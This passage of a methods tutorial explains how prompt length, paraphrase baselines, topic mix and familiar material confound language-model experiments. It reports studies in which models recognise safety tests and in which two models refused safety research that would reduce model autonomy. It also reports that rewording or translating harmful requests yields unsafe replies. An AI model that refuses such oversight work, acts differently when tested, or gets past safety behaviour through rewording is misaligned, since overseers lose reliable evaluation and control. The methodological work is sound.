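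The control prompts were longer than the strategy prompts, which makes the test stricter if extra length helps performance but easier to pass if it hurts. On Gemma, six long generic prompts did worse than one short one, so part of the 5.2-point difference could come from the control prompts lowering performance. The control prompts also contained instructions to examine logic and structure, which may not be what changes people's minds on Reddit. A control with substitute content always compares two instructions, so the result depends on which substitute the researcher chose.

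Nyoma also used substitute content, in a more convincing experiment than the one with "Note:" tokens. The model played either a bluffing game, where it had to invent a false answer to win, or a cooperative game, where it had to help a teammate with the same fact. The two prompts were nearly equal in length, and both used ordinary instructions. The lie had the higher residual rank for all 24 facts on Qwen2.5-7B and all 11 on Phi-3-mini. Adding an instruction to hide the lie raised the score further, but it also lengthened the prompt, so Nyoma does not attribute this rise to concealment.

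### Characters, words and tokens

Two prompts with the same number of characters can have different numbers of tokens. A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, usually keeps a common English word whole but breaks rare words and formulas into several pieces. If ordinary prose averages four characters per token and a mathematical problem averages three, then 240 characters make 60 tokens of prose or 80 tokens of mathematics. Devbunova matched prompts by character count, but the benchmark questions included mathematical problems while the user messages were conversational, so their token counts may still differ. Matching by word count has a similar weakness because it ignores most of the punctuation and symbols that take up tokens.

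The right unit for measuring prompt length depends on how length might affect the result. A model divides its attention among tokens, and the distance between a fact and a question also depends on the number of tokens between them, so tokens are the natural unit for matching prompts. Words may be better when a human rater reads the text.

Comparisons between models are harder because model families use different tokenizers. Two prompts that are both 100 tokens long for one model might be 100 and 110 tokens long for another. Adjusting the filler for each model gives an exact match within every model, but the models then receive different text. This is acceptable if the study compares conditions within each model. If it compares the models themselves, it is usually better to keep the text the same and report the token counts for each model. Labruna and colleagues gave all their models the same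 generic prompts and made them longer than necessary, which left some margin for differences between tokenizers.

### Length as a regression covariate

A researcher can also leave the prompts unequal and estimate the effect of length together with the effect of the treatment:

y = α + τT + γL + ε

Here y is the outcome, T is 1 in the treatment condition and 0 in the control condition, L is prompt length, and ε is the remaining error. The coefficient τ is the estimated difference between conditions at equal length. This method keeps all the data and the original wording, but it assumes that length has the same linear effect in both conditions. GPT-4.1-nano's refusals would violate this assumption, because they did not rise steadily with length in Hadeliya and colleagues' tests.

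The conditions also need to overlap in length. If every treatment prompt is longer than every control prompt, the two conditions can't be compared at equal length, and the estimate of τ depends entirely on the assumption that length has a linear effect. Partial overlap makes the estimate imprecise. Other things being equal, adding L multiplies the standard error of τ by 1/√(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variance in T that length explains. If length explains 90%, the standard error is about 3.2 times as large. Regression would have been a poor remedy for Nabi's first dataset because length almost determined which group a prompt was in.

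Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues avoided the straight-line assumption by comparing texts of similar length. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), they had language models write descriptions of fictional patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. In the full condition, the prompt specified psychological components, the causal links between them, and matching self-reports. In the simplest condition, it gave only demographic details. They used a second model to label which of five components each description contained. It found harmful coping strategies in 91% of descriptions from the full condition and 49% from the simplest, and negative beliefs in 85% and 52% respectively.

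Descriptions averaged 753 words in the full condition and 682 in the comparison condition, and a longer description has more room to mention a component. Oren and colleagues therefore paired descriptions of the same patient that were similar in length, which reduced the median difference to 16 words. The effects on coping strategies and negative beliefs remained, at 0.72 and 0.53 standard deviations of the paired differences, so length is a poor explanation for them.

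One model writes the descriptions and another takes them as input, so the meaning of this adjustment depends on the question. Matching is appropriate if the concern is that the judge favours long texts, because length is then a confound. But if the question is what the fuller prompt adds to a description, the extra words may be part of what it adds.

### When the treatment changes response length

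A researcher can fix the length of a prompt before the model replies, but response length is an outcome. If response length mediates the effect being measured, adjusting for it removes part of that effect.

Adjusting for reply length can also create an effect where none exists. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, and a test contains equal numbers of each. Under the ordinary prompt, the model writes short replies to easy problems and long replies to hard ones. A new instruction makes it write long replies to everything but does not change its accuracy, which is 70% in both conditions. A researcher who compares only the long replies will find 70% accuracy with the instruction and 50% without it. The apparent 20-point gain arises because the long replies under the ordinary prompt all come from hard problems.

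In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues studied whether rewording a prompt makes replies more diverse, but response length also changed greatly. They asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, using a plain request and five rewordings. They converted the replies to embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and style, and measured how widely these spread. The most effective rewording told the model to be a poet known for startling imagery. It raised the participation ratio, one measure of the number of dimensions the replies occupied, from 13.8 to 44.8.

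Median response length under the five rewordings ranged from 0.74 to 3.01 times its value under the plain request. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that length cannot explain the gains in diversity, because the rewording with the largest gain produced the shortest replies. Greater length therefore cannot be the only reason replies became more diverse. Short replies could still look more diverse, for example because they contain less stock phrasing. But all five rewordings increased effective rank, another measure of spread, even though some made replies shorter and others longer, so a length effect in a single direction could not produce all of these gains.

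Comparing only replies of equal length would have risked mixing the effect of the rewording with differences between models. When asked plainly for a metaphor about time, the models offered several metaphors to choose from in 132 of 750 replies, and most of these replies came from five of the 15 models. Such replies are presumably longer than those with a single metaphor, so selecting long replies from the plain condition would tend to select those five models.

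Researchers can also set response length by instruction instead of selecting replies that happen to match. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, did this to find out why large models sometimes do worse than small ones. Small models were more accurate on average on 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems. On these problems, large models wrote longer replies (202 tokens on average, against 127) and were less accurate where their replies were longer, but harder problems could cause both the longer replies and the lower accuracy.

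Hakim then ran three small and four large models on these problems with and without a length limit, which was 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension. The limit reduced the large models' median reply from 197 tokens to 78. Their accuracy rose by 26.3 points, while that of the small models fell by 3.1, so the gap between them shrank from 44.2 points to 14.8. The results varied greatly between benchmarks:

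| Benchmark | Problems selected | Small models' lead, no limit | Small models' lead, brief replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU-STEM | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| BoolQ | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |

Large models overtook small ones on MMLU-STEM and GSM8K, but these reversals are based on 11 and 13 selected problems, respectively. On BoolQ, a reading-comprehension test, the gap grew slightly. Hakim suggests that longer replies help there because the questions require the model to combine several sentences. Asking for only the answer narrowed the overall gap to 7.8 points but reduced accuracy for both large and small models.

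The way Hakim selected problems makes the size of the improvement uncertain. Large models had done badly on these problems with the standard prompt, so almost any other prompt would probably have helped the large models and hurt the small ones a little. A third prompt that changed the wording without limiting length would have shown how much of the 26.3 points came from selection, but the experiment did not include one. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, since it should have narrowed the gap on BoolQ too.

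Setting length by instruction avoids the bias from comparing different kinds of problems, because every problem appears in both conditions. But besides shortening replies, a word limit may discourage the model from reasoning in writing and make the final answer easier for the scoring software to find. Hakim's experiment therefore measures the effect of asking for brevity, which may include more than the effect of shorter replies.

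## Comparing a meaningful edit with a harmless edit

Two prompts of equal length can still differ in more than the property under study. For example, a researcher might test whether a model's diagnoses depend on the patient's gender by changing "he" to "she" and "male" to "female" in a set of case descriptions, then counting how often the diagnosis changes. This edit changes the wording as well as the gender, and some edits of this kind also change the length (replacing "man" with "non-binary person", for example). Models sometimes change their answers after any rewording, so the researcher can't conclude from a changed diagnosis that the model responded to gender.

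Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call such an edit a compound treatment, a term from causal inference for an intervention that bundles several changes. A text can convey the same change of gender through pronouns, an explicit statement or a different first name. If the model responds differently to each, the effect of gender has no single value. Yang and colleagues use a second edit as a placebo, changing the wording in a way that should not change the answer, and test whether the gender edit changes the output more. This avoids the need to find a gender edit without side effects.

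### How the test works

The researcher makes the targeted edit, such as the gender swap, and measures what share of the prompt's tokens it changed. A language model then paraphrases the original prompt, changing the same share of tokens to within 0.5 percentage points. It gets feedback on the measured share and has up to 50 attempts. In one 58-token case description, the gender swap changed one token, so the paraphrase also changed one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" in a phrase about an ache.

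The two edits have to change the same share of tokens because bigger rewordings change more answers. Yang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B paraphrases of 100 medical cases that altered between 5% and 60% of the tokens. Across this range, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% on one yes/no question and from 5% to 13% on another. The effect of a targeted edit that changes 3% of the tokens would therefore look too small next to that of a paraphrase that changes 20%.

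They also use two simpler baselines. One adds a fixed, irrelevant sentence to the start of the prompt, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment." The other samples the unedited prompt repeatedly to measure how much the answers vary at a given temperature.

The simplest measure of change is the flip rate, the share of prompts for which the model's answer differs after the edit. Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) uses the probabilities behind the answers instead. If P and Q are the model's probabilities for the answer options before and after the edit, and M is their average, then

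JSD = ½ Σₖ P(k) log₂(P(k)/M(k)) + ½ Σₖ Q(k) log₂(Q(k)/M(k))

JSD is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. It detects more than the flip rate because it registers shifts that leave the most probable answer the same:

| Probability of "yes" before and after the edit | Does the answer flip? | JSD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 → 0.85 | No | 0.021 |
| 0.55 → 0.45 | Yes | 0.007 |

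The flip rate misses the shift with the larger divergence. In simulations with known effects, Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) reliably detected moderate effects, while the flip rate was significant hardly more often than the 5% expected by chance. But JSD requires next-token probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide and which tell us little about long, open-ended replies.

For each prompt i, the researcher then subtracts the divergence d caused by the paraphrase (pᵢ″) from the divergence caused by the targeted edit (pᵢ′):

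Δᵢ = d(pᵢ, pᵢ′) − d(pᵢ, pᵢ″)

A one-sided paired t-test shows whether the mean of Δᵢ is greater than zero. Pairing helps because some prompts are so borderline that almost any edit changes the output, which affects both terms of Δᵢ. For flip rates, Yang and colleagues use a bootstrap that redraws the prompts many times and keeps each prompt's two edits together.

To check that the test can detect a real effect, they swapped the patient's gender and asked the model whether the patient was male. The swap flipped 87% of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers, 84 percentage points more than the paraphrase did.

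### Gender swaps on MedQA

MedQA is a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. Yang and colleagues removed those where gender was clinically relevant and those that did not ask for a diagnosis, which left 919 vignettes (short case descriptions). They tested two models derived from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1:

| Model | Flips after gender swap | Flips after paraphrase | p, flip rate | Mean JSD, swap and paraphrase | p, JSD |
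|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% (about 137) | 14.1% (about 130) | 0.272 | 0.101 and 0.096 | 0.285 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% (about 68) | 6.0% (about 55) | 0.038 | 0.041 and 0.032 | 0.016 |

The gender edit changed the smaller model's diagnosis in only about 7 more of the 919 vignettes than the paraphrase did, a difference chance could easily produce. Without the paraphrase as a baseline, the model would seem to change about one diagnosis in seven because of the patient's gender. Gender may still have an effect. If the bootstrap distribution is roughly normal, a p-value of 0.272 implies a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the data are also compatible with a difference of 3 points.

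On the larger model, the gender swap did have a larger effect than the paraphrase on both measures, but the difference was only about 13 vignettes. The larger model was less sensitive to both edits, and a small gender effect may be easier to detect when the paraphrase changes fewer answers. The paper's abstract reports only the smaller model's result.

### Triage decisions and pain treatment

MedPerturb, a 2025 dataset by Gourabathina and colleagues, contains 100 clinical vignettes with edits to the patient's gender or style of writing. Gourabathina and colleagues reported that these edits influenced language models more than they influenced human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis on two Llama 3.1 models with four edits: swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertainty ("maybe") and adding expressive language ("really"). The models made three decisions: whether the patient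 could manage at home, whether they needed a visit, and whether they needed resources such as laboratory tests. Yang and colleagues compared each edit with the matched paraphrase on five measures of change, for a total of 120 tests.

Only 5 of the 120 tests were significant after correction for multiple testing, and all 5 involved expressive language on the smaller model. The expressive-language edit changed the answer on whether the patient could manage at home 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. No test of the gender edits was significant.

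The matching worked well for the gender edits, with 196 of the 200 paraphrases within the tolerance. The style edits rewrote so much of the text that most of their paraphrases changed too few tokens, which made the baseline too easy to exceed. This mismatch can't explain why most style edits failed to exceed the baseline, but it could inflate the effect of expressive language. Yang and colleagues doubt that it explains the whole effect, because half of the paraphrases for the expressive-language edit reached at least 97% of their target.

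Repeated sampling was a much weaker control. They drew ten answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.7 and found that the change exceeded sampling noise in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, including the gender swap on two questions for the larger model. Twelve of the 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline on any measure. A study that compared its edit only with reruns of the original prompt would therefore have reported many more effects. Some of the difference may come from the statistics, however, because the sampling test used ten sampled answers, while the paraphrase tests used next-token probabilities or majority votes. The paraphrase tests were also stricter because they required the edit to cause a larger change than a paraphrase did.

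The Q-Pain study of 2021 found racial disparities in whether GPT-2 Large, a small, early language model, would deny pain medication. Yang and colleagues repeated its comparison of eight groups, defined by race and gender, on 50 vignettes. Five of the 28 pairs of groups differed significantly after correction, compared with seven in the original study. Paraphrasing the vignette also changed the probability of denial significantly for four of those five pairs.

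This casts doubt on the racial interpretation, but less than it may seem to. Two effects can both be significant without being equally large or having the same cause. The biggest gap was a 2.9-point higher probability of denial for Asian men than for Hispanic men, and this was the only pair whose paraphrase effect was not significant after correction. A separate regression compared race and paraphrase directly, but only for Black and Asian men against White men. It showed no significant racial effect beyond the paraphrase effect on GPT-2 Large or on two newer Qwen3 models, though with 50 vignettes it could have missed a modest one.

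### Effects with a consistent direction

JSD and flip rate measure the size of a change in output but not its direction. Suppose a model gives even odds on each of 100 yes/no questions. A gender swap lowers the log-odds of "yes", ln(p/(1 − p)), by 0.5 on every question, while a paraphrase lowers it by 0.5 on half of them and raises it by 0.5 on the rest. The two edits have identical JSD, so the paired test finds no difference between them, even though the average change in log-odds is −0.5 for the gender swap and 0 for the paraphrase.

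Yang and colleagues therefore add a regression for cases where the researcher expects a particular direction:

yᵢ(edited) − yᵢ(baseline) = β dᵢ + εᵢ

y is the log-odds of one answer, and dᵢ is +1 for a swap from male to female and −1 for a swap from female to male. If the model reacts only to the changed wording, the shifts should not follow the sign of dᵢ, and β should be close to zero.

They applied it to 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses from the Bias-in-Bios dataset, asking two Qwen3 models to identify each person's profession. Changing the subject of a biography to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by 0.49 on the 32-billion-parameter model and 0.52 on the 8-billion-parameter model. A drop of 0.5 would reduce a 50% probability of "professor" to 38%. The estimates were similar with the fixed sentence as the baseline, so this bias does not depend on which of the two baselines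 is used.

The flip rate barely showed the bias. On the larger model, the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. The log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 between biographies, which means the models were nearly certain about most people's professions. A shift of half a unit could change the answer only in the rare cases where a model was almost undecided.

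The same distinction limits what Yang and colleagues can conclude from DiscrimEval, a benchmark of yes/no decisions about people of different ages, races and genders. On the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black instead of White raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00 over 70 scenarios. None of the 14 demographic contrasts exceeded the paraphrase baseline after correction. But all these tests were non-directional, which makes them poorly suited to detecting a consistent shift of this kind. Yang and colleagues had recorded the log-odds for each contrast and its paraphrase, so they could have made a signed comparison. Without one, the result does not rule out a consistent racial effect no larger than the changes that paraphrasing causes. The MedPerturb tests were also non-directional.

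### Choosing the harmless edit

The result depends on which harmless edit the researcher chooses. On MedPerturb, both style edits produced several significant effects when compared with adding a fixed sentence, but nearly all of these disappeared when compared with a matched paraphrase. Yang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the size of the edits, since one added sentence changes far fewer tokens than a rewritten vignette.

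A paraphrase may also change the meaning. In a medical case, a slightly different word can make a symptom seem worse or the patient less reliable. The baseline then includes real effects of meaning, so the targeted edit needs a larger effect to stand out. A significant result is therefore more convincing, but a null result is weaker evidence that the edit had no effect. Researchers can reduce the problem by having people or a second model check the paraphrases, though the checkers may miss the same subtle shifts as the model that wrote them.

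A researcher who knows which words should produce the effect can use a closer control. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), a study of whether models share human illusions about time, compares passages whose cue words the researchers removed with passages they only reworded. An automatic check kept the ratio of the experimental and control passages' lengths between 0.8 and 1.25.

Another approach is to write the meaningful edit in several ways and check whether its effect stays the same. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) does this for sycophancy in models that process images and text. The researchers applied different kinds of pressure, such as a plain statement or an appeal to authority, and wrote three further versions of each. The spread between kinds of pressure was 2.1 times the spread between wordings of the same kind, on the log-odds scale. Plain statements and appeals to authority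 had clearly distinct effects, but the ranking of the weaker kinds was partly uncertain, which could have been missed with only one wording of each.

### Rewording in alignment evaluations

In safety evaluations, rewording a request can change individual results while hardly moving the average. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent 370 harmful requests to five models in the original English and in four other forms: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. Averaged over the models, the rate of unsafe replies stayed between 8% and 13% in every form. But between 5% and 13% of the requests, depending on the model, got a safe reply in the original form and an unsafe one in at least one of the others.

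Sampling noise does not explain these flips. Zhou and colleagues sent the original requests to two of the models five times each at temperature 0, and none of the 370 changed from safe to unsafe. Changes in meaning probably explain few of them, since dropping the versions that a judge model labelled unfaithful barely affected the totals. Rewording also made models refuse 6% to 18% of 250 harmless prompts that they had answered in the original form.

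A flip rate of 10% after a meaningful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model is sensitive to the edit's meaning. A difference between two overall refusal rates is more reliable evidence, because flips in opposite directions partly cancel, but harmless edits can also produce one. The Chinese translation raised GPT-4o-mini's unsafe rate from 7.6% to 13.5%, and the indirect question lowered DeepSeek-V3's from 18.9% to 6.8%. These are larger edits than a matched paraphrase, so ordinary rewording may have smaller effects.

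The judge model's instructions also affect the results. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same replies from six models using 12 judge prompts. The measured rate of harmful replies from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Even among prompts with the same structure and framing, rewording changed that rate by up to 20.1 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the full range was only 2.1 points. Most of the disagreement concerned copyright, where the rate varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 in any other category.

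Using the same judge prompt in both conditions prevents its wording from becoming a confound. The measured difference can still change with the choice of prompt, because a stricter prompt can add many points in a condition with borderline replies and almost none in one with clear replies. Zhang had no human labels for the replies, so the experiment does not show which judge prompt was most accurate.

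For sycophancy, the direction of the changes is some evidence that models respond to meaning. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) presented the same personal situations to nine open models in eight ways. Requests for validation and expressions of distress often increased agreement with the user, while a counter-argument or an instruction to judge independently tended to reduce it. General sensitivity to wording would not predict this pattern. But every variant added a line that the neutral prompt lacked, so adding an irrelevant line of similar length would be a useful control. *SyPS* also includes a small check with other wordings of the main cues.

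### Rewording in personality questionnaires

A researcher can reword several parts of a questionnaire prompt without changing its meaning. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave 13 small open models a Big Five personality questionnaire while the models played five different people. They used five equivalent versions each of the description of the person, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the answer labels, and ran every combination. Switching between two equivalent prompts typically shifted the distribution of answers by between half a step and a full step on the five-point scale.

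In most models, changing the instruction or the labels (from 1–5 to A–E, for example) affected the answers more than paraphrasing the item or the description. A researcher who used only paraphrased items as the harmless edit would therefore underestimate how much the answers depend on arbitrary choices. For many items, the choice between equivalent versions explained more of the variation in answers than the person described did. This may be partly because the descriptions contained little information about personality, as Schwager and colleagues acknowledge. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, and the person described had more influence in larger models.

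Models may also change their answers too little when an edit reverses an item's meaning. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes three models that tended to agree with statements of both a trait and its opposite, a bias of up to 1.5 scale points. A small difference between an edit and its baseline could therefore come from the model ignoring the item's content rather than from a stable trait.

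*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) found a more favourable result when it compared ways of making models simulate participants in experiments. The models' scores varied by up to 13.3 percentage points across three wordings of one design. In all four combinations of model and study, the scores varied less across these wordings than across four different designs. The comparison somewhat favours the designs, because the range of four values tends to be larger than the range of three. If all the scores came from the same normal distribution, the range of four would be about 22% larger on average.

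## How topical domain produces false differences

A matched paraphrase keeps the topic of a prompt the same, but many studies compare two separate sets of prompts, which can differ in topic. Domain can mislead researchers in three ways. If one condition contains more prompts from a domain where the model often refuses, that condition will have a higher refusal rate even if the variable of interest has no effect. An effect can also exist in one domain and disappear or reverse in another, so a finding from one domain may not generalise. Finally, if the prompts come from a famous test, the model may reproduce the published result instead of responding to the situation described.

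### Unequal topic mixes

Suppose a model refuses 60% of chemistry prompts and 10% of coding prompts, whether or not they are worded as tests. A researcher collects test prompts that are mostly about chemistry and ordinary prompts that are mostly about coding (all figures are invented):

| | Worded as tests | Worded as ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of chemistry and coding | 70/30 | 20/80 |
| Refusals in chemistry | 60% | 60% |
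| Refusals in coding | 10% | 10% |
| Overall refusal rate | 45% | 20% |
| Rate after reweighting to 50/50 | 35% | 35% |

A model might refuse 60% of prompts in one domain and 10% in another, regardless of wording. If 70% of the test prompts but only 20% of the ordinary prompts come from the first domain, the overall refusal rates are 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45% and 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. The researcher sees a gap of 25 percentage points, even though the wording has no effect in either domain. A difference in topic mix can also hide an effect in the opposite direction. If the test wording lowered refusals by 5 points in both domains, the test condition would still have an overall rate of 40%, twice that of the ordinary condition.

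Any difference between two overall rates A and B splits exactly into two sums:

A − B = Σₖ ½(aₖ + bₖ)(pₖ − qₖ) + Σₖ ½(pₖ + qₖ)(aₖ − bₖ)

Here aₖ and bₖ are the shares of prompts from domain k in the two conditions, and pₖ and qₖ are the refusal rates in that domain. The first sum comes from differences in behaviour within domains and the second from differences in the topic mix. In the example, the first sum is 0 and the second is 60 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.5 = 25.

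Stratification removes the second sum. The researcher calculates the difference between conditions within each domain, then averages these differences using one set of domain weights. Reweighting gets the same result by weighting each prompt by its domain's share of the target mix divided by that domain's share of the prompt's own condition. For a 50/50 target, a chemistry prompt has a weight of 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 in the test condition and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 in the ordinary condition.

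The correction makes the estimate less precise. With 100 prompts per condition, half of the estimate for ordinary wording comes from only 20 chemistry prompts. The standard error of the corrected difference is about 7.0 points, but it would have been 5.7 if both conditions had contained 50 prompts from each domain.

The target mix of domains matters whenever the effect differs between them. If test wording raised refusals by 20 points in chemistry and lowered them by 10 in coding, the average effect would be +5 points with equal shares of each, but −4 points with 20% chemistry and 80% coding. Researchers should therefore choose the target mix before seeing the results, for example to match real use, and also report each domain separately.

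### When stratification and reweighting fail

Both methods need the conditions to overlap in topic, just as a regression on prompt length needs them to overlap in length. If every test prompt is about chemistry and every ordinary prompt is about coding, no domain contains both kinds of prompt, and calculating the weights would require dividing by zero.

Broad topic categories can hide remaining differences between conditions, as wide bins can in length matching. For example, the chemistry prompts in one condition might ask about toxins while those in the other ask for homework help. The correction would treat them as the same because both count as chemistry.

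Domain may also be correlated with difficulty and format. Suppose all the chemistry prompts are hard multiple-choice questions and all the coding prompts are easy open requests. If this is true in both conditions, reweighting by topic also balances difficulty and format, so the comparison between conditions is sound. But the researcher can't tell whether a larger effect in chemistry comes from the subject, the difficulty or the multiple-choice format. If only the test condition uses multiple choice, format remains a confound even after the topics are matched.

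A better design applies the same manipulation in every domain. The researcher writes two versions of each chemistry prompt and each coding prompt, one as a test and one as ordinary use. Both conditions then have the same mix of topics, and the researcher can estimate the effect separately in each domain.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, matched tasks in a similar way to find out why models recognise its tests. Its tests of AI research assistants include opportunities to sabotage safety research, which rarely come up in ordinary use. A model might recognise such a test from the unusual task or from the simulated environment. To separate these two explanations, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, took logs of the institute's own use of Claude Code, a coding agent, and had a model summarise the task in each log. They then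 ran those tasks in the simulated environment, where another model plays the user and produces the tool outputs.

Claude models then compared real and simulated transcripts in pairs and chose the one more likely to be a test. On the matched tasks, most did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. When the simulated transcripts contained sabotage tasks, every model chose them as the test more often than it chose the real ones. The models therefore seem to recognise tests more from the task than from the environment. The matched sets still differed in authorship, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced all the real transcripts and each judging model had produced its own simulated ones. A model may have noticed its own style and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, which could explain some of the scores below chance.

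The same study shows how a topic control can fail during the experiment. Two of the models often refused to help with safety research, such as research that would reduce a model's autonomy. To test whether the topic was responsible, Souly and colleagues substituted ordinary goals such as improving performance in mathematics, but the models still refused some of these tasks. The model running the simulation had instructions to look for misalignment, and it sometimes made harmless tasks more objectionable. For example, it changed the mathematics task to training models to solve students' homework instead of teaching the students. Souly and colleagues removed the instruction in a further set of scenarios. Checking the topics of the final conversations as well as those of the original instructions would reveal this kind of change.

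### Effects that reverse between domains

Equal topic mixes do not help if a study covers only one domain and the effect is different elsewhere. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found such a case in τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customers' requests using a database while another language model plays the customer. Chen had the simulated customer write in English or Chinese and counted how often the agent's run collapsed. A collapse meant at least five consecutive replies of no more than two tokens each, with no use of a tool. One agent gave these results:

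| Domain | Collapses, English customer | Collapses, Chinese customer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail (540 runs per language) | 6.48% | 13.15% | +6.67 points |
| Airline (600 runs per language) | 9.67% | 4.33% | −5.33 points |

A researcher who tested only the retail tasks would conclude that a Chinese-speaking customer makes the agent less reliable, and one who tested only the airline tasks would conclude the opposite. Averaging the two differences gives 0.67 points, which would suggest that language has little effect.

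To show that an effect depends on domain, a researcher has to test the difference between the domains' effects directly. A significant effect in one domain and a nonsignificant effect in another are not enough, because two similar estimates can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. Chen subtracted the retail effect from the airline effect and got −12.00 points, with a 95% interval from −16.33 to −7.67, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal.

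The cause of the reversal is less clear. The airline domain had different tasks, different tools and a higher collapse rate with English-speaking customers, and Chen points out that comparing only two domains cannot show which of these differences was responsible. The airline runs also took place later, and the provider does not offer fixed model versions, so the model may have changed. The other agents tested in retail did not collapse with customers of either language, so the reversal may not apply to them. The simulated customer's language made no clear difference to agents' task completion rate. The result does rule out a general claim that Chinese-speaking customers make this agent collapse either more often or less often.

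The effect of a prompt change on refusals can reverse in the same way. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) ran several classic psychology experiments on language models, including the minimal-group experiment, in which people favour members of their own group even when the groups are meaningless. Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between two groups, using prompts that either named the experiment or presented the task as routine. Naming the experiment raised refusals from 14.4% to 23.8% for the textbook groups, admirers of the painters Klee and Kandinsky, but lowered them from 19.4% to 10.0% for invented groups assigned by a coin flip.

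The two changes cancel exactly, so the average effect of naming the experiment is zero. Each rate comes from 160 replies. If these were independent, the difference of 18.8 points between the two effects would have a standard error of about 6 points. But the replies came from repeated runs of a small number of items, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Bose suggests that naming the experiment makes clear that dividing points between fictional groups is harmless. This would explain the fall in refusals for the invented groups, but the study did not test it.

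The uneven refusals also affect the experiment's intended measure, how strongly the model favours its own group, because only replies that divide the points count toward the average. If the model tends to refuse when it would otherwise have shown the most favouritism, a condition with more refusals will appear less biased. Researchers cannot tell from the missing replies whether this happened.

A general claim needs evidence from many domains. Testing two domains can show that an effect is not universal, but it reveals little about where the effect holds. Thousands of extra retail conversations, for example, would not show whether a result applies to banking. In the terms of Hermann and colleagues' tutorial, domain should therefore be a random factor, and the uncertainty of the average effect then depends on the number of domains as well as the number of prompts.

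### Familiar test material

Language models are trained on descriptions of famous experiments, including their expected results. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, for example, a participant judges which of three lines matches a reference line after several other people, secretly working with the experimenter, have all given the same wrong answer. Real participants follow the group about a third of the time. If a model does the same, it may be responding to social pressure or reproducing a result from its training data.

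Bose compared the textbook task with a new version in which models matched strings of invented symbols. In both, five scripted participants gave a wrong answer before the model replied. These are the conformity rates when the prompt named the experiment and told the model that it was warm, cooperative and valued group harmony:

| Model | Textbook lines | Invented symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 2.2% |
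| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.2% | 3.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 96.7% | 85.8% |

On Llama 3.3 70B, a strong conformity effect almost disappeared with the new material, as expected if the model was recalling the original experiment. On gpt-oss-120B, 89% of the effect remained, so memory of the textbook lines explains little of that model's behaviour.

The familiar lines were not enough to cause conformity on their own, since no model conformed on the textbook version when the prompt gave no personality and did not name the experiment. When the prompt named the experiment but gave no personality, gpt-oss-120B conformed in 83.3% of trials with lines and 39.2% with symbols, while both Llama models stayed below 1%. The 46% result therefore depended on familiar material, the name of the experiment and an instruction to be agreeable together. An instruction to be agreeable is almost an instruction to conform,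 so even the part of an effect that remains with new material may come from following instructions.

The two versions of the task may also differ in difficulty. Without any group pressure, the Llama models made errors on up to 10% of the symbol problems, and Bose says correcting for these errors only partly removes the confound. Such errors can't plausibly explain a fall of 42 points, but they could matter for the smaller difference on Llama 3.1 8B. There was also only one new version, so the fall might reflect something about matching symbols rather than unfamiliarity in general.

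Another of Bose's experiments, on framing, shows why an effect may grow when the material is new. In a framing experiment, people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, and they choose certainty more often when the prompt describes the outcomes as gains than when it describes them as losses. When the prompt named the experiment, the difference on gpt-oss-120B was 62 points for the textbook disease outbreak and 79 points for an invented non-medical scenario. When the prompt did not name it, the difference was about 2 points for both. Recall of the textbook figures alone would not explain the larger effect in the invented scenario. The model could also have learned that framing experiments are supposed to show a difference between gains and losses, and it could apply that knowledge to any scenario, so new surface content does not remove this kind of recognition.

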